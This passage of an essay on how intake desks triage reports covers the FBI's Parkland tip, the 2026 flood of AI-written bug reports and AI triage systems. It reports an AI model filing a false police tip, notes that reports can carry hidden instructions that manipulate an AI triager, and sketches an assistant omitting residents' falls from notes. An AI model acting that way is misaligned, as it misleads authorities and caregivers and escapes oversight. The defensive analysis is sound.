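Record-keeping remained poor. Required documents were missing from 22 of the 24 investigation files from 2018 and 2019 that needed them. Of 182 issues under review in September 2021, 74 (41%) lacked the score that staff were supposed to use to set priorities. Preliminary evaluations in the 2018–2019 sample had stayed open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. The 2023 audit concentrated on these later stages, so it does not show whether the first reading of complaints had become more accurate.

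### The FBI's call about Nikolas Cruz

On 14 February 2018, Nikolas Cruz, a 19-year-old former student, killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about him. Its deputy director set out the timeline for the Senate in *Statement of David Bowdich* (Bowdich, 2018).

The first warning arrived in September 2017, when a man in Mississippi reported a comment posted on his YouTube page under the username "nikolas cruz": "Im going to be a professional school shooter." The FBI's national tip line opened a lead and sent it to the bureau's office in Jackson, Mississippi. An agent and a local officer interviewed the man, and the agent searched FBI databases and public sources. The office closed the lead on 11 October.

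The official accounts give different reasons for this closure. Bowdich said the agent believed nobody could determine who had posted the comment. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018), agents could have asked YouTube for help but thought the local federal prosecutor's office was unlikely to agree. Inside Edition's *FBI Releases Report Showing How They Ignored Warning Signs About Nikolas Cruz* cites an internal FBI report in which the agent and a programme manager concluded that the comment was not a threat.

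The agent's reason for closing the lead matters to anyone who finds it later. If the agent closed it only because they could not identify the comment's author, a tip naming a real Nikolas Cruz should have reopened the case, whereas a judgment that the comment was harmless might have reassured a later reader.

On 5 January 2018, a close friend of the Cruz family called the tip line. She gave Cruz's name and age, and said he had bought several weapons, threatened his mother with a rifle and mutilated small animals. She also said he wanted to kill people, and she worried he might shoot up a school. She had already contacted the Parkland police and wanted someone to look into it.

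The call-taker searched the FBI's databases, which linked the call to the closed YouTube lead. She consulted her supervisor, who told her to close the matter because it had "no lead value", as Bowdich recounted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Preventable Violence in America* (2018). The supervisor had not listened to the call. Nobody sent the information to an FBI field office or to the local police.

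The two employees remembered their conversation differently and neither had documented it, so the FBI could not establish whether the call-taker had mentioned the YouTube lead to her supervisor. The supervisor either dismissed two related warnings or judged the second without knowing about the first.

Bowdich gave a partial explanation, saying he understood that the supervisor had seen the case as a local matter, partly because the caller had already contacted the Parkland police. Nobody at the FBI checked what the police had done. He also said the call-taker had focused on the lack of a particular school, date or time. She had not asked the standard probing questions, according to the House Oversight Committee, so she may have missed a chance to learn more.

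Her database search also found no criminal record. The subcommittee's chairman said people had called law enforcement to Cruz's home at least 39 times, but officers had never arrested him. A clean record meant only that the database listed no arrests, so it was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed.

### What the FBI changed

FBI inspectors made 16 recommendations, and the bureau had begun acting on nine of them by the House hearing in March 2018. It doubled the number of supervisors reviewing tips and added one at night. It also required supervisors to personally review calls like the one about Cruz, and gave staff a display that highlights words such as "bomb" and "school shooter" in incoming tips.

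Bowdich said the FBI wanted to prevent call-takers from making such decisions alone. That rule would not have helped in January, because the call-taker did consult her supervisor. Requiring the supervisor to hear the original call addresses the failure more directly. The word display would probably have flagged the friend's call, but it cannot highlight a danger described in words that nobody has added to the list.

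Representative John Rutherford, a Florida Republican, called the closure a personnel mistake, not a policy problem. Bowdich agreed that policy should have led staff to pursue a call like this, but said the FBI was also changing its procedures. The missing notes support the case for that change, because even a careful supervisor could not have reconstructed the decision if the procedure allowed staff to close a warning without writing down why.

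After the attack, call-takers sent far more leads to field offices. Bowdich called this "a bit of an over correction" but thought it was better than the opposite. He said the FBI still had to reduce the leads to a manageable number.

Outsiders had limited opportunity to question the FBI about its reforms. WGCU News (2018) reports that the bureau sent Florida's commission on the shooting a letter instead of a witness. The letter arrived more than two weeks after officials said they had sent it.

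### How the two failures compare

| | NHTSA | FBI tip line |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014 and one first reader | About 1.5 million calls and electronic tips in 2017 and more than 160 staff |
| Categories | Inconsistent part codes separated related reports | Staff found the related lead, but the supervisor apparently saw a local matter |
| Supervision | The division chief called his oversight of the first screener "minimal" | A supervisor approved the closure without hearing the call |
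| Records | Screeners did not have to record reasons until 2013, and often omitted them afterwards | Nobody documented the conversation that led to the closure |
| Feedback | Staff said they received little feedback on their screening | Officials discovered the wrong closure after the attack |

Workload differed greatly between the two offices. If all 160 FBI staff handled tips and worked as many days a year as NHTSA's screener, each would have received about 40 a day. This rough estimate suggests that the call-taker had much more time per report than NHTSA's screener. She also had time to hear the caller's account, search several databases and consult a supervisor. Overwork is therefore a weaker explanation for the FBI's closure of the tip, though Bowdich thought the volume of calls might explain why the two employees remembered their conversation differently.

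The FBI supervisor had to rely on the call-taker's summary, much like an engineer at an AI company who reads a platform's summary without opening the original report. If the summary leaves out the strangest detail, the second reader cannot correct the mistake.

Both offices also failed to make clear who was responsible for a case after closing it. NHTSA's panel asked for monitoring that stopped when one employee left, and the FBI's supervisor apparently assumed that the Parkland police were dealing with Cruz. A note naming the person responsible would have made both gaps easier to notice. An AI company creates the same gap when it tells a reporter to contact a different team without forwarding the report.

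### The problem of hindsight

Investigators looking for a missed warning after a disaster know which one was real, but the staff who first read it had to judge it among thousands of others. Detailed accounts of the GM and Parkland failures cannot show how often the same routines led staff to correctly close worthless reports.

Congress examined one wrong closure by the FBI in detail, without comparing it to the very large number of other closures. Bowdich told the House that before the attack about 2% of tips became leads in Guardian, the system in which staff had logged the YouTube comment. At that rate, about 1.47 million of the 1.5 million tips in 2017 did not become Guardian leads. WHYY's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* reports his estimate that one call in ten becomes a lead, which may include leads outside Guardian.

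Nobody has published how many callers each year name someone with guns who might attack a school, or what happens after staff close those calls. But even if only one such call in 500 preceded an attack, the threshold model implies that staff should phone the local police each time, because the effort is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

The case against the FBI's closure therefore doesn't depend entirely on hindsight. Bowdich said staff would often phone a local agency about an immediate threat even when they saw no federal crime. The 2007 decision by NHTSA's panel is harder to judge fairly. Its members misunderstood how air bags worked, but the apparently ordinary complaint rate gave them some reason to wait.

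The DOT auditors also reduced the problem by examining decisions they had not chosen for their connection to the GM defect. They reviewed 56 proposals from 2013 to investigate defects in cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA declined 32 and had no documented justification for 18 of those. The auditors also examined complaints from late 2013 that advanced screeners had decided not to pursue, and found no documented justification for about 57%. These samples show that poor records were common, but they don't show whether the decisions were wrong. Measuring how often they were wrong would require something like rereading a random sample of closed reports.

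It is also uncertain what a better decision would have achieved. Bowdich was not sure that the FBI could have arrested Cruz, who had no felony record and had bought seven guns. An interview might have stopped him, delayed him or made no difference. An NHTSA investigation in 2007 would have depended partly on GM's cooperation, and the auditors did not assess whether GM had disclosed everything it knew about the switch. The investigation might have exposed the defect within months, or stalled while the agency waited for GM's answers.

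## What does a flood of machine-written reports do to triage?

Most people who complained to NHTSA or called the FBI had to make some effort. In 2026, language models removed most of the effort of filing a security report. Anyone with a chatbot could send a bug bounty programme a long, technical report within minutes, describing a flaw that might not exist, and reports began to arrive faster than staff could check them.

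### More real flaws and more imaginary ones

HackerOne announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026. The share describing an exploitable flaw had held steady at about 25%. For every 1,000 reports a year earlier, programmes would therefore have received 1,760 by March 2026. Of the additional 760, about 190 would have described exploitable flaws, and staff would have had to rule out the other 570.

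Growth continued after March. Lee (2026), HackerOne's head of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that report volume in the third quarter was 130% higher than a year before. Lee dates the change to February 2026 and calls January part of a "human-only submission era". That division is too sharp, because Zheng and colleagues noted in 2025 that Daniel Stenberg, who founded the curl software project, was already complaining about AI-generated reports. But the increase in 2026 was large. In *Agents vs. agents*, the software company Elastic counts more than 1,390 bounty reports in the first half of the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

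Real and false reports rose together because the same tools produce both. A model can help a skilled researcher find a flaw that people have overlooked for years, or help a beginner submit a guess. The beginner might win a bounty and loses little if the guess is wrong. Several people may also run similar tools on the same public code and report the same bug. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a triager describes handling 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and usually three to five duplicates as well.

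Triagers can close obvious junk quickly. Casey Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's triage queues, writes in *Needle problem?* (2026) that the greater burden comes from reports that look real, take a skilled person an hour to check and turn out to be nothing. Before language models, a convincing report took some knowledge to write, so good writing was weak evidence of a real flaw. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how triagers have lost this shortcut. They now have to work out whether a well-organised report describes anything real.

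A flood of machine-written reports could hurt honest reporters too. A parent who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a dangerous dose may submit something that looks just like a junk report. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that AI-discovered reports received less follow-up. Those reports may have been worse, or maintainers may have stopped trusting them.

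Ellis reports figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue didn't exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but 24% of 10,000 is still 2,400 reports a month. Ruling them out takes at least 2,400 hours, which is full-time work for about 15 engineers. Before the rise, at roughly 1,000 reports a month, even a 42% rate would have meant only 420 hours at an hour each. The 24% is based on Microsoft's own verdicts, so it would include any real flaws that its engineers wrongly dismissed.

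### Caps, pauses and demands for proof

In March 2026, Google's open-source bounty team began to require stronger proof because many AI-generated reports invented ways to trigger a bug or described bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát*, from the Hungarian news site HWSW, adds that Google asked for this proof in its more important projects and stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in the others.

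On 1 October, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme still takes reports about the software supply chain, and Google has promised an update in early 2027. Flaws closely linked to Google's AI products belong to a separate bounty programme (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*), so the pause doesn't close the main route for reporting them.

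Since June 2026, Apple has capped the number of new reports that a researcher can have open at once and imposed a 30-day cool-off period. Apple told the Financial Times that researchers "can easily request an increase", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Ticong (2026) notes in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple has not disclosed the cap. Apple's bounty guidelines set out a separate penalty for people who repeatedly send ineligible reports, including unvalidated AI findings. Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days, unless a report comes with particularly strong technical proof, and may permanently remove anyone it has paused more than twice.

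Other programmes closed or added barriers. HackerOne paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for reports of flaws in open-source software since 2012, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). HackerOne also began requiring proof of identity from anyone submitting to a paid programme. The curl project ended its paid bounty, and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one, according to the software company Splunk.

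### Whether the limits are worth it

Apple defends its penalty by arguing that investigating worthless reports can delay the repair of serious flaws. Exhausted staff may also leave. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) finds that maintainers describe the flood as a cause of burnout and withdrawal, and cites a project that received seven reports within 16 hours. A cap also shifts some of the work back to the sender. Someone with 50 suspected bugs and a small quota has a reason to check which ones are real. Where many people run the same tools, if one person can't submit a flaw, another may well do so.

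Ellis accepts limits as a temporary measure but thinks they are wrong as a permanent one. A real vulnerability is a risk whoever found it, and turning the finder away because the queue is full doesn't reduce that risk. He writes that a false positive wastes an hour, while a false negative means missing the bug and perhaps losing the researcher's willingness to report again. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. He would rather improve triage and give researchers better training and tools. His background gives him a reason to favour open submissions, though he also blames his own industry for persuading companies to value volume.

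According to Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, the Italian security firm Bynario used AI to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks, including one that could let an attacker take full control of a Mac. Apple's cap on reports blocked the submission. Apple contacted the firm and began reviewing its findings after the Financial Times took up the story. 9to5Mac does not mention whether Bynario had asked for a higher limit, as Apple intended in such cases. Supporters of the cap could also argue that it exists to control this kind of volume, since Bynario has only seven people.

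Like the deterrents Lipsky described in welfare offices, a cap on reports turns them away before anyone reads them. This leaves less evidence than wrongly closing a report does, because the company may have no copy of a report that its form rejected.

A cap on reports per person is probably less harmful than a demand for proof when the failure is of a kind nobody has named yet. The parent with one screenshot of a pharmacy chatbot will never reach the cap, but can't supply a reliable way to reproduce the answer. A blanket pause would block the parent along with everyone else. Little is known about how many good reports any of these measures turn away. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), which studied similar restrictions on code contributions, leaves their effect on legitimate contributors to future research.

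Public tip lines have fewer defenses because they must accept reports from frightened people who have no proof and may not want to give their names. They can also receive reports that no person decided to send. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little police time. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". An identity check or a cap on reports per sender might not stop an AI agent from filling in a form that anyone can use.

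### Do people miss what they rarely see?

A longer queue may also make staff worse at noticing an important report. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to the same effect, and that it is hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether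 they had been right. This also increased false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people.

Valid reports are too common for these results to apply to them directly. About one in four HackerOne submissions proved exploitable, and about three in four submissions to Microsoft apparently gave engineers something to fix. Reports of a new type of dangerous failure are much rarer. If the number of such reports stays the same while the queue grows tenfold, each report in the queue is a tenth as likely to be one of them.

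The closest experiment to this situation is in *How did I miss that?*, in which twelve people searched for both specific targets (particular objects) and categorical targets (anything of a certain kind). When the categorical targets were the rare ones, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. The gap closed only when categorical targets were four times as common as specific ones. A triager faces a similar mixture when asked to recognise well-known security flaws and also watch for "anything dangerous".

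But the people in these experiments looked at pictures for seconds, while a triager may spend an hour testing a report's central claim, which makes it hard to overlook. The effect seems most likely to matter in a very quick first reading, like the one NHTSA's screener gave each complaint. Even then, a triager has to judge whether a strange statement is important as well as notice it, and the experiments did not test that judgment.

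### Can AI do the sorting?

Software already closes many reports without a person. Lee writes that HackerOne's agents handle close to half of all submissions, taking the clear cases of spam, duplicates, "informative" and "not applicable" reports. He says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but he gives no error rate. He also counts some "informative" reports as clear-cut, even though that code is vague.

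If AI agents closed 100,000 reports and got 99% right, they would still get 1,000 wrong, and that accuracy rate would not show whether the mistakes were trivial or dangerous. HackerOne sends a closed report back to a person if the researcher comments on it, but this helps only researchers who object.

Elastic publishes more detail about its system, which costs about $2 a report. An AI model analyses each report in eight stages, a separate review challenges the analysis, and in some cases the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. Its recommendations matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. This match rate is less impressive because most reports fail. The system rejects about 70% of them at the analysis stage, and if humans had rejected a similar share, a program that rejected every report would have matched them about 70% of the time.

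Elastic doesn't publish the share of valid reports that the system would have rejected, which is the figure that matters most for wrong closures. Two other results show how uncertain it is. On a sample of 300 past reports, the system agreed with humans 84% of the time (its accuracy), and humans had accepted 68% of the reports that it recommended accepting (its precision). Treating every verdict as a simple yes or no, those percentages are compatible with very different miss rates:

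| Accepted by humans, per 100 reports | Recommended by the system | Valid reports missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 39 | about 4 | 12% |
| 25 | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| 20 | about 11 | about 12 | 62% |

All of these figures also depend on the assumption that past human decisions were correct. If an analyst wrongly closed a report in 2023, the system scores higher for making the same mistake.

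Elastic has a person make the final decision and says it is not comfortable with an AI system closing bounty reports on its own. But Elastic's system receives only reports that HackerOne's AI has already marked for validation, so an agent may close a report before anyone at Elastic looks at it.

Language models can also accept a report's claims too readily. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system adopted the report's own language without checking it. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tested eight models on 240 bounty reports, likewise links severity errors to how people write reports. A phrase such as "could lead to" can make a remote possibility sound urgent. Someone who describes a serious failure modestly may therefore be at a disadvantage.

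More junk makes automatic sorting less reliable, even if the software doesn't change. A filter that wrongly passes 10% of worthless reports will pass 10 out of 100, but 100 out of 1,000, while the number of real reports it passes stays the same. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) tested this with software-generated warnings about code. With four false alarms for every real flaw, the trained models scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Treating every warning as real scored 0.33, so the models were still useful.

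Reports about AI systems can also contain text that manipulates an AI triager. Someone reporting a flaw like Rehberger's might include the hidden instructions as evidence, and the triager could follow them. Elastic considers manipulation through a report's text the most likely attack on its system. As a precaution, the model that reads reports can only write a recommendation, which other software posts for staff to review.

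### Old categories and new failures

Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argued in *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019) that Lipsky's officials can reconsider what a rule is for before applying it to a new kind of case, whereas an algorithm applies the categories it learned from old cases until someone corrects it. By then it may already have harmed the person whose case it got wrong.

Today's language models weaken part of that argument. A conventional classifier has to assign each case to a category from its training data, but a language model can assess who might get hurt by a failure that has no label, and can follow an instruction to pass on anything that fits no category. Staff can also correct it by editing its instructions instead of training a new model. Elastic did this in five rounds, which raised accuracy on its sample from 75% to 84%.

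The argument about correction still applies from one case to the next. Elastic's system starts every report from the same instructions and does not yet learn from outcomes, partly so that nobody can gradually shift its judgment with a series of misleading reports. A person who puzzled over an odd report may recognise a similar one the next day, but the system won't connect the two unless someone changes its instructions. Elastic also found that adding new rules could reduce the model's attention to the old ones.

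Elastic designed its system to require stronger evidence for types of report that staff have rarely accepted. This improved accuracy more than any other change, and it makes sense for ordinary reports. But if staff have accepted only 5% of reports in a category, a new and dangerous failure that resembles the other 95% will need stronger evidence because of reports that have nothing to do with it. Elastic doesn't reject any category automatically, so the report could still get through if the reporter has strong evidence.

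Elastic tested its system on reports with known outcomes, so the tests can't show how well the system would handle a type of failure its staff had never seen. The company calls performance on novel reports "the number that matters".

### When caseworkers see a machine's score

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person uses the machine's advice sensibly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied this in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports.

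The study found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant relationship between scores and decisions overall. Caseworkers considered very high and very low scores but found the middle of the range uninformative. One said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually explained why the software was wrong instead of reconsidering.

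Some of their explanations were good. Caseworkers had reason to trust the report over the score, because the software used a family's history but not the contents of the new report. It could give a low score to a child with a fresh injury and no earlier contact with the authorities. In both cases where the score mattered, the team had decided not to open an investigation. After seeing scores of 16 and 20, one team reconsidered some unexplained cuts, and the other alerted colleagues who were already looking into the family.

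The study covers one county soon after it introduced the software. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and discussed it as a group before looking at any score.

At Elastic, by contrast, the AI reads the report itself, so an engineer can't dismiss its advice for the reason the caseworkers gave. The engineer also receives a full written analysis before deciding, which may encourage too much agreement instead of too little. Elastic could test this by asking some engineers to record their own verdict before opening the analysis.

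## How should forms, categories and closing rules treat a failure nobody has named?

The first reader of a report, whether a person or an AI agent, sees only what the form collected and can choose only from the outcomes the desk allows. If the form has no room for an unfamiliar failure, or no closing code fits it, the desk can lose a report that a careful reader would have kept.

### A form that accepts every flaw

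Longpre and colleagues surveyed existing reporting systems and then built a common form, FLARE-AI. It covers any flaw in any company's AI system, including those that have hurt nobody yet and those that involve no attacker.

The form opens with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the question about abuse material stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material as evidence may be a crime. The other two answers sort the report into four types:

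| | Harm has already occurred | No harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | Security incident: a thief has used hidden instructions to steal a customer's files | Vulnerability: Rehberger's flaw in Claude |
| No malicious use is apparent | Real-world incident: Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT | Hazard: the pharmacy chatbot before any child falls ill |

FLARE-AI widens what people can report, and on its form Rehberger would not have had to decide whether his finding was a safety or a security issue. But it does not oblige any company to accept a report, and Anthropic's triager would still have checked his against Anthropic's scope list when it arrived.

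The answers also determine which later fields appear and which AI developers, security agencies and incident databases the form suggests as recipients. The reporter can send one report to several of them, or download it and send it themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default, so if every recipient discards the report, only the reporter still has it.

Only six fields are required, including the system, a description and the kind of impact, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

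### What the 49 experts disagreed about

Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of their reporting form to 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to act. As a compromise, the form has a few compulsory fields and shows others only when earlier answers make them relevant.

Recipients also wanted fixed menus, because software can sort the answers, while reporters wanted to describe problems that fit no menu. *AI Incident Collection*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the same trade-off between structured information, which is easier to analyse, and untidy detail, which helps people gain new insights. FLARE-AI puts free-text boxes beside its menus. The free text matters most for a new type of failure, because a menu can list only failures that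 somebody has already thought of.

The form's designers moved the impact categories from the end of the form to before the written description, so that the categories would guide what people wrote. This change may work against reports of failures nobody has named, because someone who has just selected "misinformation" may then describe an odd failure as misinformation. Putting the description first would avoid this but make reports less uniform. Longpre and colleagues report no comparison of the two orders.

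Security researchers asked for an "unknown" option in fields that need specialised knowledge. An early version of the form lacked one for the AI system, which forced some people to give a wrong answer. A parent using the pharmacy chatbot, for example, may not know who made the model behind it, and a wrong guess sends the report to the wrong company. The researchers also warned against making "unknown" too tempting, since developers need the model and version to find a fault. Academics raised a similar problem with a question about causes, because outsiders usually can't tell whether training data or hidden instructions produced a failure.

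The academics also pointed out that some failures, such as a chatbot agreeing too much with its users, look minor in one conversation but severe across a whole society. FLARE-AI now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, which should help a triager see why a report of mild flattery might matter.

Nobody has yet measured whether any of this improves triage. When security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had found, they ran into confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates and triage to future work. The form may bring in more good reports without making triagers less likely to close them.

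### What happens to "other"

Every set of categories needs a label, such as "other" or "none of the above", for reports that match nothing else. In *Residual Categories*, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star (2010) describes using these labels as discarding information that someone considers irrelevant or outside the system's purpose. She compares them to the household junk drawer, which holds both useless things and things somebody may need later.

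A vague label is the quickest one to choose. Jacques Bertillon, a French statistician who worked on the international list of causes of death, estimated that more than half of the causes recorded in Paris in 1900 would count as "other" if all the vague categories were combined. The list's designers had spread those categories among the specific ones. Spreading them out keeps some information, since "data exposure, other" tells a later reader more than "other" alone, but it hides how much the system fails to classify. An intake desk could put a separate "other" under each heading and still count the total every month.

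It would also help to record why a report ended up there, because the reason determines what to do next. Someone has to study a report that matches no category, decide who handles one that matches several (as the Claude ticket did), and ask the sender about one that is too unclear to classify.

To be useful, a residual category needs an owner, a named person who must read the reports in it and whose successor inherits the job. NHTSA's monitoring of the Cobalt air bags lapsed because nobody inherited it. Each report also needs a review date, because reports set aside without one tend never to be reviewed. Finally, the desk needs a rule for creating new categories, or the owner will reread the same puzzling reports without changing how triagers sort the next one.

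It would be a mistake to create categories based only on the number of cases. Star examines the classification of occupations used in Australia and New Zealand, which puts a job in a "not elsewhere classified" group if too few people do it. She notes that this rule would put the prime minister in that group, and that a similar rule for diseases would do the same with rare cases of bubonic plague. She also recalls that in the early years of AIDS, patients who were not gay men, such as people infected through blood transfusions, remained uncategorised for several years. An AI desk could therefore create a category after, say, five similar reports, or after a single report if the failure could kill someone.

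Once a new category exists, someone has to search the old reports filed under "other" for ones that belong in it. This is easier if triagers keep the reporter's description separate from their own guess about the cause. A description such as "The chatbot gave a dose for the wrong weight" will still be accurate after engineers change their minds about why it happened.

### How an incident database handles ambiguous cases

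The editors of the AI Incident Database originally accepted only reports of harms and near harms. Their paper, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), reports that two years after the launch, a backlog of reports that didn't meet this criterion had built up in the review queue. Those reports still showed where AI might cause harm, so the editors proposed a second tier called "issues", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected.

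McGregor and colleagues give the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had not accepted these as an incident and were waiting for a known case in which the system misidentified someone. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy, but that would have been contentious. The reports could enter the database as an issue before anyone settled that argument. McGregor and colleagues also expect an issue tier to encourage disclosure, because a company could report a problem before it was classified.

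In the AI Incident Database, a "variant" is an event with the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms as a known incident. Editors can attach a variant to the existing record instead of starting a new investigation. This saves work when one product fails thousands of people in the same way, but a careless editor could hide a new failure by recording it as a variant of an old one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns that calling the events "related" is usually safer if the system is unknown or the mechanism differs substantially. A bounty triager could apply the same test before closing a report as a duplicate.

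*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes why even experienced editors still face ambiguity. Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm stopped. Other harms fall on society without an identifiable victim, such as a recommendation system that allegedly showed more election fraud content to the people most inclined to believe it. Some facts cannot be known, because nobody kept the logs or can establish what would have happened without the AI.

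One of the database's classification schemes handles missing facts by marking each technical judgment as "known" or "potential". It also stores the passage that supports the judgment and the annotator's reasoning, so that another editor can upgrade or downgrade it later. A triager could likewise record "potential data exposure" without having to prove it first. These labels will not eliminate disagreement. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced differences between annotators but did not remove them.

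Under the current guide, an editor who cannot tell whether a report belongs to a known event should preserve the report and seek a review rather than guess. The guide's exclusions, such as the one for model errors that stay inside testing, are only presumptions. Editors can depart from a rule when following it would make a record less accurate, but they should briefly note the reason if the departure affects something important, such as which event a report belongs to.

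Atherton and McGregor discourage "Unknown" as a shared tag in a database, where it groups unrelated developers as though they were one and distorts the totals. They prefer a broader description that the evidence supports, such as "chatbot developers", or a blank. The advice that Longpre and colleagues received concerns a different use, on forms, where "unknown" records what one reporter doesn't know.

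Company triagers can copy these habits only in part. The editors have no engineers waiting for an answer, so keeping an uncertain report causes them little trouble. McGregor and colleagues also don't say how large the backlog was, so it is hard to judge how much work a similar tier would create elsewhere.

### Closing rules that keep the report

A company can make it easier for its triagers to keep a report by changing what they are allowed to do with it. In the earlier threshold model, the triager lost 1 unit for a wrong escalation, another unit for making a case to the engineers, and an expected 4 units for missing a real failure, so the triager escalated a report only if it had more than a 40% chance of being real.

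A triager who receives a misdirected report can tell the reporter to send it to another address. This takes the triager almost no effort, but the report is lost if the reporter gives up. Under a transfer rule, the triager forwards the report and keeps it on their own list until the other team accepts it. If 30 reports a week need a transfer and each takes five minutes, the desk spends two and a half hours a week on them, plus the receiving team's time. Two teams might also pass a report back and forth, so after one refusal a named manager should decide who takes it. The triager needs the reporter's permission to send a report to a different company, because the report may contain private conversations or details of an unfixed flaw.

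Some reports describe a real failure that the desk cannot repair. A triager might now close such a report as "informative". A separate code, "real but not ours", would let the triager acknowledge the failure without asking an engineer to do anything, which would remove most of the fear of annoying one. Researchers could also use it to find these reports later. The company's lawyers may dislike a written admission that a failure is real. The code could also become a polite way to dismiss people, so the triager should have to name someone who can deal with the problem or, if nobody can, pass the report to the owner of the residual category.

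**A written reason.** A required explanation narrows the gap in work between closing a report and escalating it. If r is the work of writing the reason, the threshold for escalation becomes

p > (E + c − r) / (E + M)

If writing a reason takes a quarter of a unit, the triager's threshold falls only from 40% to 35%. Making mistakes easier to find has a larger effect. If readable reasons raise the share of wrong closures that are discovered from 2% to 5%, M rises from 4 to 10 and the threshold falls to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that giving a reason will achieve little if nobody reads it.

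A useful reason for closing a report includes what would change the decision, for example "could not reproduce this on the current version; reopen if a second user reports it". At one minute each, writing reasons for 1,000 closures takes nearly 17 hours, so obvious spam should need only a code. Letting an AI model draft the reasons would save that time, but it would also remove the small effort that makes a triager reconsider closing the report.

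A hold keeps a report open until a set date without asking an engineer to act. Suppose holding a report causes the triager a loss of 0.1 units and gives the company a 50% chance of catching a real failure later. The triager's expected loss is 4p from closing the report and 0.1 + 2p from holding it. Holding is better for the triager whenever p is above 5%, so many reports that the triager would otherwise have closed stay open.

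In the same calculation, when p is below about 63%, the triager loses more by escalating (2 − p) than by holding. Reports with a 40% to 63% chance of being real, which used to go straight to an engineer, would now wait. A desk should therefore forbid holds when someone could get hurt before the review date, and keep the wait short for everything else.

When a report on hold misses its deadline, the process should bring it to somebody's attention, as NHTSA's reformed process did by sending overdue proposals to a review panel. HackerOne's 30-day rule closes the report instead.

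### One report at two desks

Imagine a care home manager uses an AI assistant to write handover notes and book doctors' visits. She notices that three notes each left out a resident's fall. In each case, mentioning the fall would have required the assistant to book a visit. Notes did mention falls when a nurse had already booked the visit. Nobody has come to harm. She doesn't know which company's model the assistant uses, and three notes could be a coincidence.

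At a conventional intake desk, she opens a bounty form that requires a vulnerability type and a model. She picks "other" and guesses the model. The triager reads that an AI system wrote inaccurate notes, finds "hallucinations" on the exclusion list, closes the report as informative after two minutes and suggests the feedback button. The detail about bookings, which might be the dangerous part, stays in the closed report.

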